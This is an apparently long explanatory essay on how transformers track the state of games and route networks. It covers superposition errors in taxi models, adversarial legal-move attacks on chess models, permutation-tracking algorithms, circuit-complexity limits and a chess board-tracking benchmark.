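The model represents 4,516 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. In fact, 90% of their variation lies in just 244 dimensions. Researchers call this overlap superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48 degrees on average, so a strong signal for one intersection also produces a signal about two-thirds as strong for its neighbour. This does no harm while the true signal is clearly the strongest, but a wrong intersection can influence the next turn when that signal weakens or other activity in the same dimensions grows.

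The rides that produced the impossible map create these conditions. Their starts and destinations were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The model imitates random walks, so it wanders, and on long rides it can still be far from its destination after 60 turns. At that point, the signal for the current intersection becomes much weaker. States with at least 60 turns behind and 20 ahead made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the states in these rides, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

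The researchers could identify the current intersection from the activations with 99% accuracy, yet 8.5% of the rides contained an illegal turn. These figures are compatible because the accuracy is measured per step, and a ride has many steps. In a separate sample, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal at 1.5% of steps, or about once in a ride of 65 turns. The model recovered within five turns about two-thirds of the time, helped by the stored positions from before the error.

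Many slips don't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. When Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns, 91% were closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. Confusing two intersections in the same group doesn't change which turns are legal next, so the illegal turns come from more serious failures.

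| Failure | Share of illegal turns | State of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intersection takes over | 25% | A wrong intersection that partly overlaps the true one has the strongest signal |
| Leak | 24% | The true intersection is still strongest, but weaker signals favour an illegal turn |
| Corruption | 29% | The true signal is so weak that the strongest one has little overlap with it |
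| Giving up | 16% | A signal to stop the ride is active, and there is a lot of interference |

In most of the rest, the model gave illegal turns less than 0.1% probability in total, and sampling happened to pick one. The leaks are counterexamples to the first premise of the argument from illegal moves. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the strongest signal identified the correct intersection.

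Several edits to the model's activations support this explanation. When the researchers removed the interference in the leak cases, the probability of illegal turns fell by 90%. In rides that were going well, adding the direction for a wrong intersection to the activations made the model's top choice illegal in up to 48% of cases, and every one of those turns would have been legal at the added intersection.

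They also tried a continuous repair, adding the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every turn. This raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, removing about two-thirds of the failures. The model couldn't apply this repair by itself, because it depends on an outside program that tracks the true position. But the repair would have helped little if the later layers had no usable map.

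Forced detours are harder for the model. The researchers used a procedure from Vafa and colleagues, replacing the model's turn 75% of the time with the legal turn it rated least likely, provided the taxi could still arrive within the limit of about 100 turns. The model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of these rides. No single forced turn did noticeable harm, but together they kept the taxi far from its destination on a route unlike anything in the training data. The continuous repair strengthened the position signal but raised the share of completed rides only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

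### What survives of the earlier verdict

The reanalysis shows that an impossible map rebuilt from the random-walk model's output does not mean the model lacks a good internal map. It also suggests why the original control was misleading. That control changed the label of a single turn and left the rest of the ride correct. But when the model loses track of its position, its next several turns may all fit a different part of the city, and the rebuilding procedure has to add a nonexistent street to get there. A few such failures could distort a map far more than the same number of wrong labels.

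In this model, the same-position test did not measure whether the activations encoded the same position. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The activations encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 98% for destinations up to 4 turns away to 17% for those more than 60 turns away.

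The earlier verdict still holds for the other two models.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection correct in the street probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| All legal turns readable from an intersection's direction | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Rides with no illegal turn, distant destinations | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

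The shortest-route model finds nearly perfect routes of the kind it trained on and has a working goal compass, but little in it corresponds to a network of streets. Its weak score for identifying intersections is partly due to the method, since a trained probe in a separate experiment identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time. But teleportation using that probe's directions succeeded in only 20.5% of cases, so most of the information the probe detected had little effect on the model's turns.

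The original coherence tests had also ranked the random-walk model first, and they correctly showed that it is unreliable on unusual rides. A correct map in layer 18 doesn't help a traveller if the model gives directions through a building. The results of Beckmann and colleagues change the explanation for these failures, and therefore the likely remedy. Two smaller random-walk models, trained for six passes through the data instead of the large model's one, represented the streets about as well but lost their place at most a third as often. Longer training may be part of the reason.

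### Attacking chess models with legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity took a more direct approach to finding failures, in chess. An attacking program plays White against the model and always makes legal moves, but chooses them to make the model break the rules. Each game starts from ten moves of a training game, and the model always plays its most probable reply. The researchers compared five ways of choosing White's moves:

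- a random legal move;
- the legal move that the model itself rates most probable;
- the legal move that the model rates least probable, as in the taxi detours;
- the legal move that makes a probe's reading of the board most inaccurate;
- the legal move after which some illegal reply has the highest probability.

The table gives the share of 1,000 games in which the attack succeeded against models trained with standard next-token prediction.

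| White's choice of move | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 67% | 11% |
| Most probable | 42% | 17% | 29% |
| Least probable | 95% | 52% | 7% |
| Worst for the probe | 89% | 54% | 6% |
| Best for an illegal reply | 99.6% | 97% | about 39% |

These models make legal moves between 96.3% and 99.9% of the time in ordinary games, but those averages don't show whether a model follows the rules in every game. All 24 models in the study made errors, as did another 24 with a different transformer design, which is conclusive evidence that none of them does.

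The attacks' success rates overstate how often the models make illegal moves, because they also count games in which the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. Under the strongest attack, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly predicted the end in 50.2%. When White played the most probable moves against the Lichess model, it made an illegal move in only 3.0% of games and wrongly predicted the end in 21.2%. About 70% of the Lichess training games had ended before checkmate or a draw under the rules, mostly by resignation, so predicting an early end may be a good imitation of human players rather than a mistake about the board.

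The Lichess model's apparent strength depended on familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 20 random moves, the strongest attack succeeded 67% of the time, rising to 86% after 60 random moves. The taxi model had the same weakness in states that were rare in training, but nobody has shown that overlapping directions cause this weakness in chess.

More training data helped most consistently. Training the model on all the legal continuations at each point, instead of only the one played, also helped, since this separates illegal moves from merely bad ones. With 10 million random games, this change lengthened the average game under the strongest attack from 51.5 moves to 81.4, counting each player's moves separately. The attacks still succeeded overall, partly because many of these models collapsed once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training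 data. Training the model jointly with a board probe made almost no difference here either.

The attack on the probe was meant to test whether the model's moves depend on the board that the probe reads. It made the probe much less accurate, but it was often less effective than random moves at provoking illegal replies. For the Lichess model, only 19% of the illegal replies it provoked would have been legal on the probe's board. The other 81% were illegal on that board too, but the model still played them. For the model trained on 500,000 random games, the share that would have been legal was 39%, so mistakes about the position seem to matter more in weaker models.

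This is evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct board when the model makes an illegal move. It doesn't show that the models ignore the board in earlier layers, because the probe read only the last layer.

The kinds of error fit this too. The most common ones could come from either a wrong board or a failure to apply the rules to a correct one. They included choosing a piece that could not legally move, for example because it was blocked or could not answer a check, and breaking a more complicated rule, such as those for castling. Trying to move a piece from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, clearly suggests a wrong board, but these errors were less common.

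### Why models merge positions with the same legal moves

Training a model only to predict legal moves encourages it to group positions that allow the same next moves, because it can predict the next move equally well without telling them apart. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this grouping by examining how models learn new tasks. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained an existing Othello model further on a small sample of labelled games, and examined the labels it predicted for other games. If the model generalises by board, two games that reach the same board should get the same label, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones.

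The transformer with earlier Othello training did poorly. It scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as a transformer without that training. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the transformer without that training. It gave more similar answers to different boards when those boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves.

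Despite this result, the models may still have encoded the differences between those boards, since linear probes on a similar Othello model read almost every square correctly. A model that learns a new task from a few examples tends to rely on the most prominent features in its activations. After training on legal moves, the most prominent feature is likely to be the set of legal moves. The experiment measures which features the model relies on, so it can miss others that a probe could detect.

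Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how the same training can produce both results. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, for example, Black's knight on c6 has no effect on White's 27 legal moves, so predicting White's next move does not require the model to represent it. But training can still lead the model to encode the knight in two ways. First, later tokens can read the information through attention when it becomes relevant, so errors at those tokens also shape what the model stores at the current one. Second, a transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a computation that helps elsewhere in the game also runs at this token.

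They measured these influences by retraining an Othello model and splitting each training update into its sources. The direct pressure to predict the next move strengthened the representation of squares that affected the legal moves, but had no clear effect on the other squares. The two indirect influences strengthened the representation of the other squares too. Consistent with this, linear probes could still read the other squares, but less accurately at every layer than the squares that mattered for the next move, and the gap grew in later layers.

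The taxi models show how the grouping can develop during training. Beckmann and colleagues followed one of the smaller random-walk models through 300,000 updates and found that it learned which turns were legal at an intersection before it learned which intersection it was at. By update 3,000, the directions for 98% of intersections gave the correct set of legal turns, but only 22% of intersections could be identified on at least nine visits out of ten. By the end, 99.6% could be identified that reliably, and most intersections were still grouped by their legal turns.

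Merging matters most when a difference has no effect for a long time and then decides whether a move is legal, like the lost castling rights in the game where both kings moved forward and back. A transformer that hasn't tracked the loss still has the tokens for e1e2 and e2e1. It can work out the castling rights from them when needed, if it has learned to attend to those moves and has enough layers left to use the result.

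## How a fixed number of layers can work out the position

A 12-layer model can't update a board 80 times in a row, but it can search the move list for the few moves that affect a particular square, or work out the joint effect of small groups of moves and then combine the results. Both methods can need far fewer layers than there are moves. The number of layers depends on the game and the notation.

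### Looking up the last move

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, a reader who wants to know what stands on f3 can find out in three steps.

1. Find the last move that names f3, which is g1f3.
2. Check whether f3 is its source or its target. A source square would now be empty. Here f3 is the target, so it holds whatever stood on g1.
3. Find the last earlier move that names g1. There is none, so the piece is the one that starts the game there, a white knight.

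The same steps show that e2 is empty, because e2e4 started there, and that d2 still has its pawn, because no move starts or ends there. Castling and en passant need extra checks.

A transformer can do each search with one round of attention. But the search for g1 can't start until the search for f3 has found g1f3, so it has to happen in a higher layer. Each move the piece makes adds another search. If a bishop has gone f1c4, c4b3 and b3d5, tracing it back from d5 takes four searches, one for each move and one to confirm that no earlier move included f1. A rook that has moved 20 times would take 21 searches, which is more than a 12-layer model can do in sequence.

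Computer scientists have a shortcut for following such chains, called pointer jumping. In one layer, the token for each move stores a link to the same piece's previous move. In the next layer, it follows that link and copies the one stored there, which leads one move further back. Every token does this at the same time, so each repetition doubles the links' reach, from 1 of the piece's moves to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, and about six layers are enough for the rook. None of the experiments described so far shows a chess model doing this, but the architecture allows it.

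Othello is less suited to lookup than chess, because the move list doesn't record the flips. Whether a move to D3 flipped the disc on D4 depends on the discs further along that line, and each of those has its own history of flips. So instead of following one piece through its own moves, as in chess, the model would have to trace the histories of other discs at every step.

### How notation changes the task

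In standard algebraic notation, one search identifies the piece on f3 however often it has moved, because "Nf3" names it. It is harder to tell which square the piece left. Suppose White has knights on c3 and g1, which both attack e2, and the next move is Ne2. The notation adds a letter to distinguish the knights only if both could legally make the move. If a black bishop on b4 is pinning the c3 knight to the king on e1, the move is written simply as Ne2, and the reader has to notice the pin to know that g1 is now empty. In UCI notation the move is g1e2, which includes the starting square.

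*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to describe this trade-off. It sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels by what an update does to a variable, using examples from programming:

- a one-time write sets a value that never changes again;
- a write by value replaces the old value with a stated one, as in x = 4;
- a self-referential write computes the new value from the old one, as in x = x + 5;
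- a write by reference takes the value from another variable, as in x = y, or swaps two variables.

Each level includes the ones before it. Different parts of a chess position fall at different levels, and for some parts the level depends on the notation.

| Part of the position | UCI notation | Standard algebraic notation |
|---|---|---|
| Piece arriving on a square | By reference: g1f3 puts the contents of g1 on f3 | By value: Nf3 puts a knight on f3 |
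| Square that a piece leaves | By value: g1f3 empties g1 | Depends on which knight could reach f3 |
| White's right to castle kingside | One-time: disappears when any move names e1 or h1 | One-time, but a rook move may not show which rook moved |
| Side to move | Self-referential: every move switches it | Self-referential: every move switches it |

The same work gathers and extends proofs about what each architecture can handle in sequences of any length. Ordinary attention with fixed numerical precision can handle roughly up to one-time writes. With more precise arithmetic inside attention, it can also handle some tasks with writes by value, but not all. An idealised transformer whose heads attend only to their best matches, with precision that grows slowly with the input, can handle self-referential writes too. It cannot handle writes by reference in general unless a long-standing conjecture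 about circuits is false.

Those proofs don't rule out tracking a game of 80 half-moves in either notation, but the notation can still affect how easily a model learns. Toshniwal and colleagues used piece labels, which turned some writes by reference into writes by value. The labels helped a great deal when there were few training games, but hardly at all when there were many.

### Three ways to combine a list of actions

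To study how transformers combine actions, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a much simpler world than a board. The state is the order of three or five objects, and each action is a permutation, which rearranges them. If x_1, x_2 and so on are the actions, the state after t of them is their product, read from left to right:

s_t = x_1 x_2 ⋯ x_t

They considered several algorithms that a transformer might use to compute this. In the rules below, h(t, l) is what the vector for token t stores after layer l. Each vector starts by storing its own token's action, so h(t, 0) = x_t.

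The sequential algorithm applies one action per layer. Token t keeps its action until the previous state is ready, and then updates it:

h(t, l) = h(t−1, l−1) · x_t when l = t

This is the literal use of s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t), and it needs 100 layers for 100 actions.

A constant-depth algorithm needs the same number of layers for any length, but it exists only for some tasks. Rearranging three objects is one of them. Think of the objects as the corners of a triangle. Every rearrangement is a rotation by r_j steps, where r_j is 0, 1 or 2, followed by f_j flips, where f_j is 0 or 1. A flip reverses the direction of every later rotation, so the final state depends on two sums:

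F_t = f_1 + ... + f_t (mod 2)

R_t = ±r_1 ± ... ± r_t (mod 3)

r_j gets a minus sign if an odd number of flips come before it. One group of layers can count the flips up to each token, and another can then add the signed rotations, so the model doesn't need to go through the list in order.

The associative algorithm, or associative scan, joins neighbouring groups of actions:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)

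After l layers, token t stores the product of the latest 2^l actions, or of all the actions so far if there are fewer. Seven layers are enough for 100 actions, because 2^7 is 128.

Li, Guo and Andreas looked for these algorithms by training linear probes to read the current state at each layer and by using an intervention called prefix patching. To patch, they took two sequences that differed only in the first action and so ended in different states. They ran the model on one sequence, but at a chosen layer they replaced the vectors of the first k tokens with those from the other. If the output switched to the other sequence's final state, the relevant information about the first action was still in those k vectors at that layer.

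| Algorithm | States a probe can read after layer l | Tokens that must be replaced at layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The first l | The first l |
| Constant depth | All of them, once a fixed number of layers has run | Only the first token in early layers, then the whole sequence |
| Associative scan | About the first 2^l | About the first 2^l |

### Eight swaps in three layers

Suppose the objects A B C D E are in slots 1 to 5. Eight swaps then each exchange the contents of two slots: 1–2, 2–3, 4–5, 1–4, 3–5, 1–2, 2–4 and 3–4. Doing them one at a time gives BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ECABD, ECDBA, CEDBA, CBDEA and finally CBEDA.

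An associative scan reaches the same answer in three layers. In the table, five digits describe the effect of each group of swaps. Each digit is the slot whose contents end up in the slot at that digit's place, so 23145 means that slot 1 receives what was in slot 2, slot 2 what was in slot 3, and slot 3 what was in slot 1.

| After layer | Group effects needed for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 23145. Swaps 3–4: 52314. Swaps 5–6: 21543. Swaps 7–8: 14235 |
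| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 53124. Swaps 5–8: 24153 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 32541 |

To combine two groups of swaps, the model uses each digit of the later group to look up a digit in the earlier one. In the last layer, the first digit of 24153 means that slot 1 receives whatever was in slot 2 after the first four swaps. The second digit of 53124 is 3, so that object is C, which started in slot 3. Repeating this for the other slots gives 32541, which turns ABCDE into CBEDA.

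The method works because grouping doesn't affect a product, so (x_1 x_2)(x_3 x_4) gives the same result as applying the four actions one by one. Mozer and colleagues allowed for this exception in their argument about depth, in which a series of updates collapses into one function of the starting state and the history.

The scan also complicates the use of probes. After layer 2, the vector for the eighth swap stores the effect of the last four swaps, but not the current order of the objects. A probe for the current order would fail at that layer, even though the model had already done much of the computation needed to find it.

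Chess moves in UCI notation can combine in much the same way. The pair e2e4 e7e5 gives a table in which e4 receives the contents of e2, e5 receives the contents of e7, and e2 and e7 become empty. A table that lists a source square or "empty" for each of the 64 squares takes about 385 bits, which would easily fit in a vector of 768 numbers. Eight rounds of joining tables in pairs would cover 256 half-moves.

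Special moves make the tables more complicated. If the piece on e1 is a king, e1g1 is castling and also moves the rook from h1 to f1, whereas a queen or rook on e1 would move alone. A group of moves from the middle of a game doesn't show which piece was on e1 when the group began, so its table has to allow for both cases.

The combined effect of several Othello moves doesn't fit in a small table. Which discs a move flips depends on the colours along its lines, so the combined effect of ten moves can differ for an enormous number of starting boards. A scan is still possible in theory because the number of boards is finite, but a general table of effects would be far too large for any real model to store.

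### What trained models learned

Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects, and another million for five objects. They trained models to output the state after each permutation and set aside a tenth of the sequences for analysis. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers, already trained on ordinary text. Others started from larger or smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 models, or random weights.

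The models learned one of two mechanisms. Some matched the associative scan in both tests. The share of states that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and so did the number of tokens that had to be replaced to change the answer. Attention in the later layers of these models also became sparser and formed a tree-like pattern, as expected if each layer joins two groups.

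The other models first computed the parity of the state, meaning whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce it. Parity rules out half of the possible states, 60 of the 120 orders of five objects, and the model then narrowed down the rest with a scan. Three kinds of evidence support this account:

- Probes could read the parity in early layers, long before the full state.
- Some early attention heads attended mainly to actions of odd parity, and counting those actions gives the parity of the state.
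- Replacing activations in the middle layers could restore the rest of the state but leave the parity wrong.

For three objects, the activations for the six states formed a triangular prism, with parity along one axis and three clusters around it.

Which mechanism a model learned depended largely on chance, and the order of the training data could determine it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had previously trained on text, and the parity method if they had not. Training a model to predict parity first also led it to use the parity method.

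The trained models showed no sign of the sequential algorithm, which could not have handled 100 actions in 12 layers anyway. The absence of the constant-depth algorithm is more surprising, because one exists for three objects. One possible reason is that a constant-depth algorithm can still need many layers. The construction in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses eight layers of idealised attention to count modulo any prime, so a count modulo 2 followed by a count modulo 3 would take 16 layers, while a scan of 100 actions takes seven. Shorter constructions may exist, since some of the trained models computed parity within a few layers, but it would be hard to use fewer layers than a scan at this length.

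A model that uses one of these algorithms must show the matching probing and patching patterns, but showing them doesn't prove that it uses the algorithm. The trained models also didn't behave like perfect versions of either algorithm. They were almost always right up to a length close to that of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The models with a plain scan tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. In the others, parity stayed correct for longer than the full state did.

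That drop probably occurs because the models learned to join groups only over the distances they needed in training. A sequence of 100 actions never requires a head to attend 128 tokens back, so nothing in training would teach it to. A lack of layers doesn't explain the drop, since a scan would cover 4,096 actions if each of 12 layers joined groups in pairs.

Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use these mechanisms for other kinds of state tracking. Other methods may be possible, since the taxi model relied mainly on stored estimates of its recent positions. A chess model could also combine several methods, using lookup for a piece that has moved once and something closer to a scan for one that has moved many times.

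### Why five objects are harder than three

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some tasks need more layers as the input grows. The theory describes computations as circuits of simple gates and asks how deep a circuit must be, where depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The circuits may grow wider as the input gets longer, though only at a polynomial rate. Their gates can take any number of inputs, and besides AND, OR and NOT they include threshold gates, which check whether at least k inputs are 1.
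- NC1 contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve if their depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer resembles a TC0 circuit because attention, like a threshold gate, can combine any number of inputs at once, and a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this result, but mainly shows that state-space models, a popular family of recurrent models, have the same limit.

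The number of objects determines which side of the presumed boundary the problem of tracking their order falls on. For three or four objects, the problem breaks down into a fixed series of counts, like the flips and rotations of the triangle. Mathematicians call a group of permutations with this property solvable. The group of all permutations of five objects, S5, is not solvable. One can separate out parity, but the remaining group of 60 even permutations, A5, does not break down any further.

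David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking the order of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into it. His proof uses permutations to compute logic. It combines two permutations, P and Q, in the sequence "do P, do Q, undo P, undo Q". If either permutation is missing, the steps for the other cancel out. The objects can end up in a new order only when both are present, so the sequence acts as an AND gate.

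With five objects, the result of one such sequence can serve as P or Q in a larger one, to any depth of nesting. A list of permutations can therefore encode a logical formula of any complexity, and tracking the objects through the list evaluates the formula. The construction fails with three or four objects because a few levels of nesting always return every object to its starting place.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers that could track five objects over any number of moves would therefore put all of NC1 inside TC0. If the two classes differ, no such transformer exists, however it is trained. A model could still be right on nearly every sequence and fail only on rare ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a stronger result about A5. Under the same assumption, constant-depth circuits do essentially no better than guessing on long random sequences of permutations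 from A5, so they are right about one time in 60.

Experiments with small models broadly fit the theory, though the results don't match the boundary between the two classes exactly. Merrill and colleagues measured the fewest layers a model needed to score over 90% at each sequence length. They tested three tasks with 60 possible states each, based on the non-solvable group A5, a solvable group in which the order of actions matters, and addition modulo 60. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on both tasks in which order matters, while a simple recurrent network needed only one layer at every length. A study by He and colleagues found that the performance of transformers that had to answer at once collapsed when sequences became too long, and that with more layers this happened at longer lengths.

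Constant-depth circuits exist for the solvable group, so according to circuit theory it should not have required more layers. Merrill and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to express those circuits, or may be able to express them but have trouble learning them. Either way, whether TC0 and NC1 differ matters less for trained models than one might expect, because the models need extra layers for longer sequences even in this case, where the circuits do not.

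### Hiding permutations in a chess game

Merrill and colleagues also proved that tracking a chess position in UCI notation is as hard as tracking five objects. In their version of the problem, which ignores draws, the input is a starting position and a list of moves, and the output is the final position, or a special null value if any move was illegal.

Their starting position has a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. These are the five objects. The following 12 half-moves swap the pieces on a8 and c8:

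a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1

The piece from a8 moves through a7 and c7 to c8, and the piece from c8 moves through c6 and a6 to a8, while White uses its turns to move a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar lists of moves swap any other two of the five pieces, and a series of swaps can produce any permutation. Checking whether the rook is on a8 at the end shows whether the first object has returned to its original place.

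The trick depends on the notation. All of Black's moves in the list run along ranks and files, so a rook or a queen could make any of them, and the UCI move "a8a7" doesn't show which piece moved. In standard algebraic notation the same move would be "Ra7" or "Qa7", and finding the rook would take one search for the last move that began with "R". But writing the list in that notation requires knowing where the rook was, which is the problem the list is supposed to encode. Merrill and colleagues therefore limit their claim to UCI notation and say standard notation may be easier.

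The same distinction applies outside chess. The paper doesn't prove anything about stories in general, but it notes that a story in which Alice and Carl trade coins can encode permutations. The trade is a write by reference because it doesn't specify which coin each person had. The paper also notes that the format of one well-known object-tracking test is not hard in this sense.

### What the limit means for real games

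The argument that a transformer cannot track chess depends on an unproved conjecture, games of unlimited length and a fixed number of layers. All three affect how far the argument applies to real games.

The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ remains open, even though AI settled many old problems in theoretical computer science in 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in the field that OpenAI released by early October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but no separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far, but says it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact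 State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), also from November, still describes the separation of TC0 from NC1 as a standard conjecture.

A proof of the conjecture may be a long way off. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) points out that nobody has proved any explicit problem too hard for threshold circuits of reasonable size once their depth exceeds a small constant. If the conjecture is false, suitable constant-depth circuits exist, but transformers might still fail to learn them, as they seem to with the solvable group.

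The limit is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the list of moves grows without end, and it doesn't give a length at which a 12-layer model must fail. Real chess games can't grow without end, because a game is drawn after 75 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move, unless the last move is checkmate. The construction with the rook and queens uses neither captures nor pawn moves, so under the full rules it can fit at most 12 swaps, or six in a game of 80 half-moves. Ordinary games contain nothing like these sequences, and most pieces move only a few times.

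The number of layers is the easiest condition for developers to change. A transformer can track any such system with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions, as an associative scan does. In the ideal case, 80 half-moves take seven rounds of joining and 160 take eight. A real model may need more than one layer per round, and it also needs layers to check paths, find pins and choose a move. But doubling the length of a game adds only one round, so a shortage of layers would not by itself explain a sudden collapse between move 40 and move 80.

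Some newer models may not have a fixed depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report from September that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a term that usually means running the same layers several times before producing a token. The argument about constant depth still applies if the number of repetitions has a fixed maximum, though with a larger constant. If the number can grow with the length of the game, it no longer applies, and even the sequential algorithm becomes possible.

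## Accuracy as the game gets longer

If a transformer combined moves in a perfect associative scan, doubling the length of a game would add only one round of work. Accuracy would then fall slowly as games got longer, or not at all. In trained models it often falls faster, and the reason can be hard to identify because a longer game changes three things at once.

- There are more updates to combine. A rook that had moved once by half-move 20 may have moved ten times by half-move 100.
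- There is more text to search. To find the last move to f3, attention has to pick it out from among more moves, many of which look similar.
- Tokens appear at places in the list that the model never met in training. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place, so if no training game reached token 300, the vector for that place is still close to its random starting values. Many newer transformers use rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. This works at any length, but very long distances are still unfamiliar to the model.

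The last of these may explain why many of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models collapsed after 150 moves, the length of their longest training games. Experimenters could partly separate the effects. For example, writing the same game one character at a time makes the text several times longer without adding updates. In most chess experiments, however, all three grow together.

### Ten million games with the board as the answer

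The most detailed measurements come from the Chess-World-Model benchmark, which Walker and Lyons released in May 2026 and later revised. Its training set is ten million Lichess games from March 2025. Each move is one token that encodes the source square, the target square and any promotion.

After every move, the model has to output 75 labels: 64 for the squares, one for the side to move, four for castling rights, two for the en passant square and four for FEN's two move counters. Exact-state accuracy is the share of positions for which all 75 labels are right.

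Walker and Lyons's models receive the correct contents of every square after every move, which is about as favourable as training can be. A model trained to predict moves gets only indirect evidence about most of the board. The results therefore test what a transformer can learn, but they don't show what it would learn by predicting moves.

Each of the three test sets has 10,000 games. The first contains human games from April 2025, which average 69 half-moves. In the second, both sides chose legal moves at random until the game ended, after 328 half-moves on average. For the third, Walker and Lyons cut the random games to the same lengths as the human ones, so that they could compare random and human games of equal length.

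The table compares the largest transformer, which has six layers and 37 million parameters, with Mamba-3, a recurrent model of similar size.

| Test games | Transformer: positions exactly right | Transformer: whole games right | Mamba-3: positions exactly right | Mamba-3: whole games right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 69 half-moves on average | 99.96% | 99.61% | 99.99% | 99.76% |
| Random, same lengths | 97.38% | 76.62% | 99.03% | 89.38% |
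| Random, played to the end, 328 half-moves on average | 72.93% | 4.87% | 81.13% | 10.83% |

A transformer can therefore learn to work out the full position almost perfectly in human games of ordinary length. It does not do this by remembering games. The transformer's accuracy was still 99.95% when Walker and Lyons left out the roughly 17% of positions in the human test games that follow a sequence of moves that also begins a training game.

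Random games are harder to track than human games of the same length, even though every move token in them also occurs somewhere in the training games. Human games have regularities that a model can use instead of carefully tracking the board. In a human game, for instance, e1g1 is usually castling, but in a random game it could easily be a queen or rook moving from e1 to g1. A model that relies on such regularities will do well on human games but make mistakes on random ones.

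Smaller transformers were much worse, including on human games.

| Transformer | Human games | Random, same lengths | Random, played to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 million parameters | 26.69% | 12.38% | 2.63% |
| 2 layers, 8 million | 74.44% | 39.10% | 8.58% |
| 4 layers, 18 million | 99.86% | 92.51% | 59.45% |
| 6 layers, 37 million | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |

The jump between two and four layers fits the idea that working out a position takes several rounds of attention, but it doesn't prove it, because the larger models are also wider. Recurrent models needed fewer layers. A two-layer recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet, got 99.12% of positions exactly right in human games and 88.43% in random games of the same lengths.

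### Why the errors come in runs

An exact-state accuracy of 97.38% sounds as if it should ruin most games. If errors were independent, the chance of getting through a game of 69 half-moves without one would be

0.9738^69 ≈ 0.16

so only about 16% of games of that length would be perfect. The transformer actually got 76.62% of the random games of human length completely right, which means that its errors are concentrated in a minority of games. The published figures imply about 18,300 wrong positions spread over 2,338 games, or roughly eight in each game that had any.

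A run like this can start when a model mistakes a bishop for a queen, because the label for that square stays wrong until the piece moves, someone captures it or the model corrects itself. The model could be carrying its board forward, mistakes included. It could also be rebuilding the position from the full list after every move, since it would be reading almost the same list each time and would probably misread it in the same way. Mamba-3, which does carry a state forward, averaged about six wrong positions per flawed game on the same test, so we can't tell from the length of the runs which method a model uses.

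### What goes wrong in very long games

Walker and Lyons also measured accuracy at different points in the full random games. The last column gives the transformer's accuracy on individual labels.

| Half-moves played | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer, single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 100.00% | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 96.01% | 95.07% | 99.85% |
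| 160–180 | 79.95% | 88.99% | 86.80% | 99.68% |
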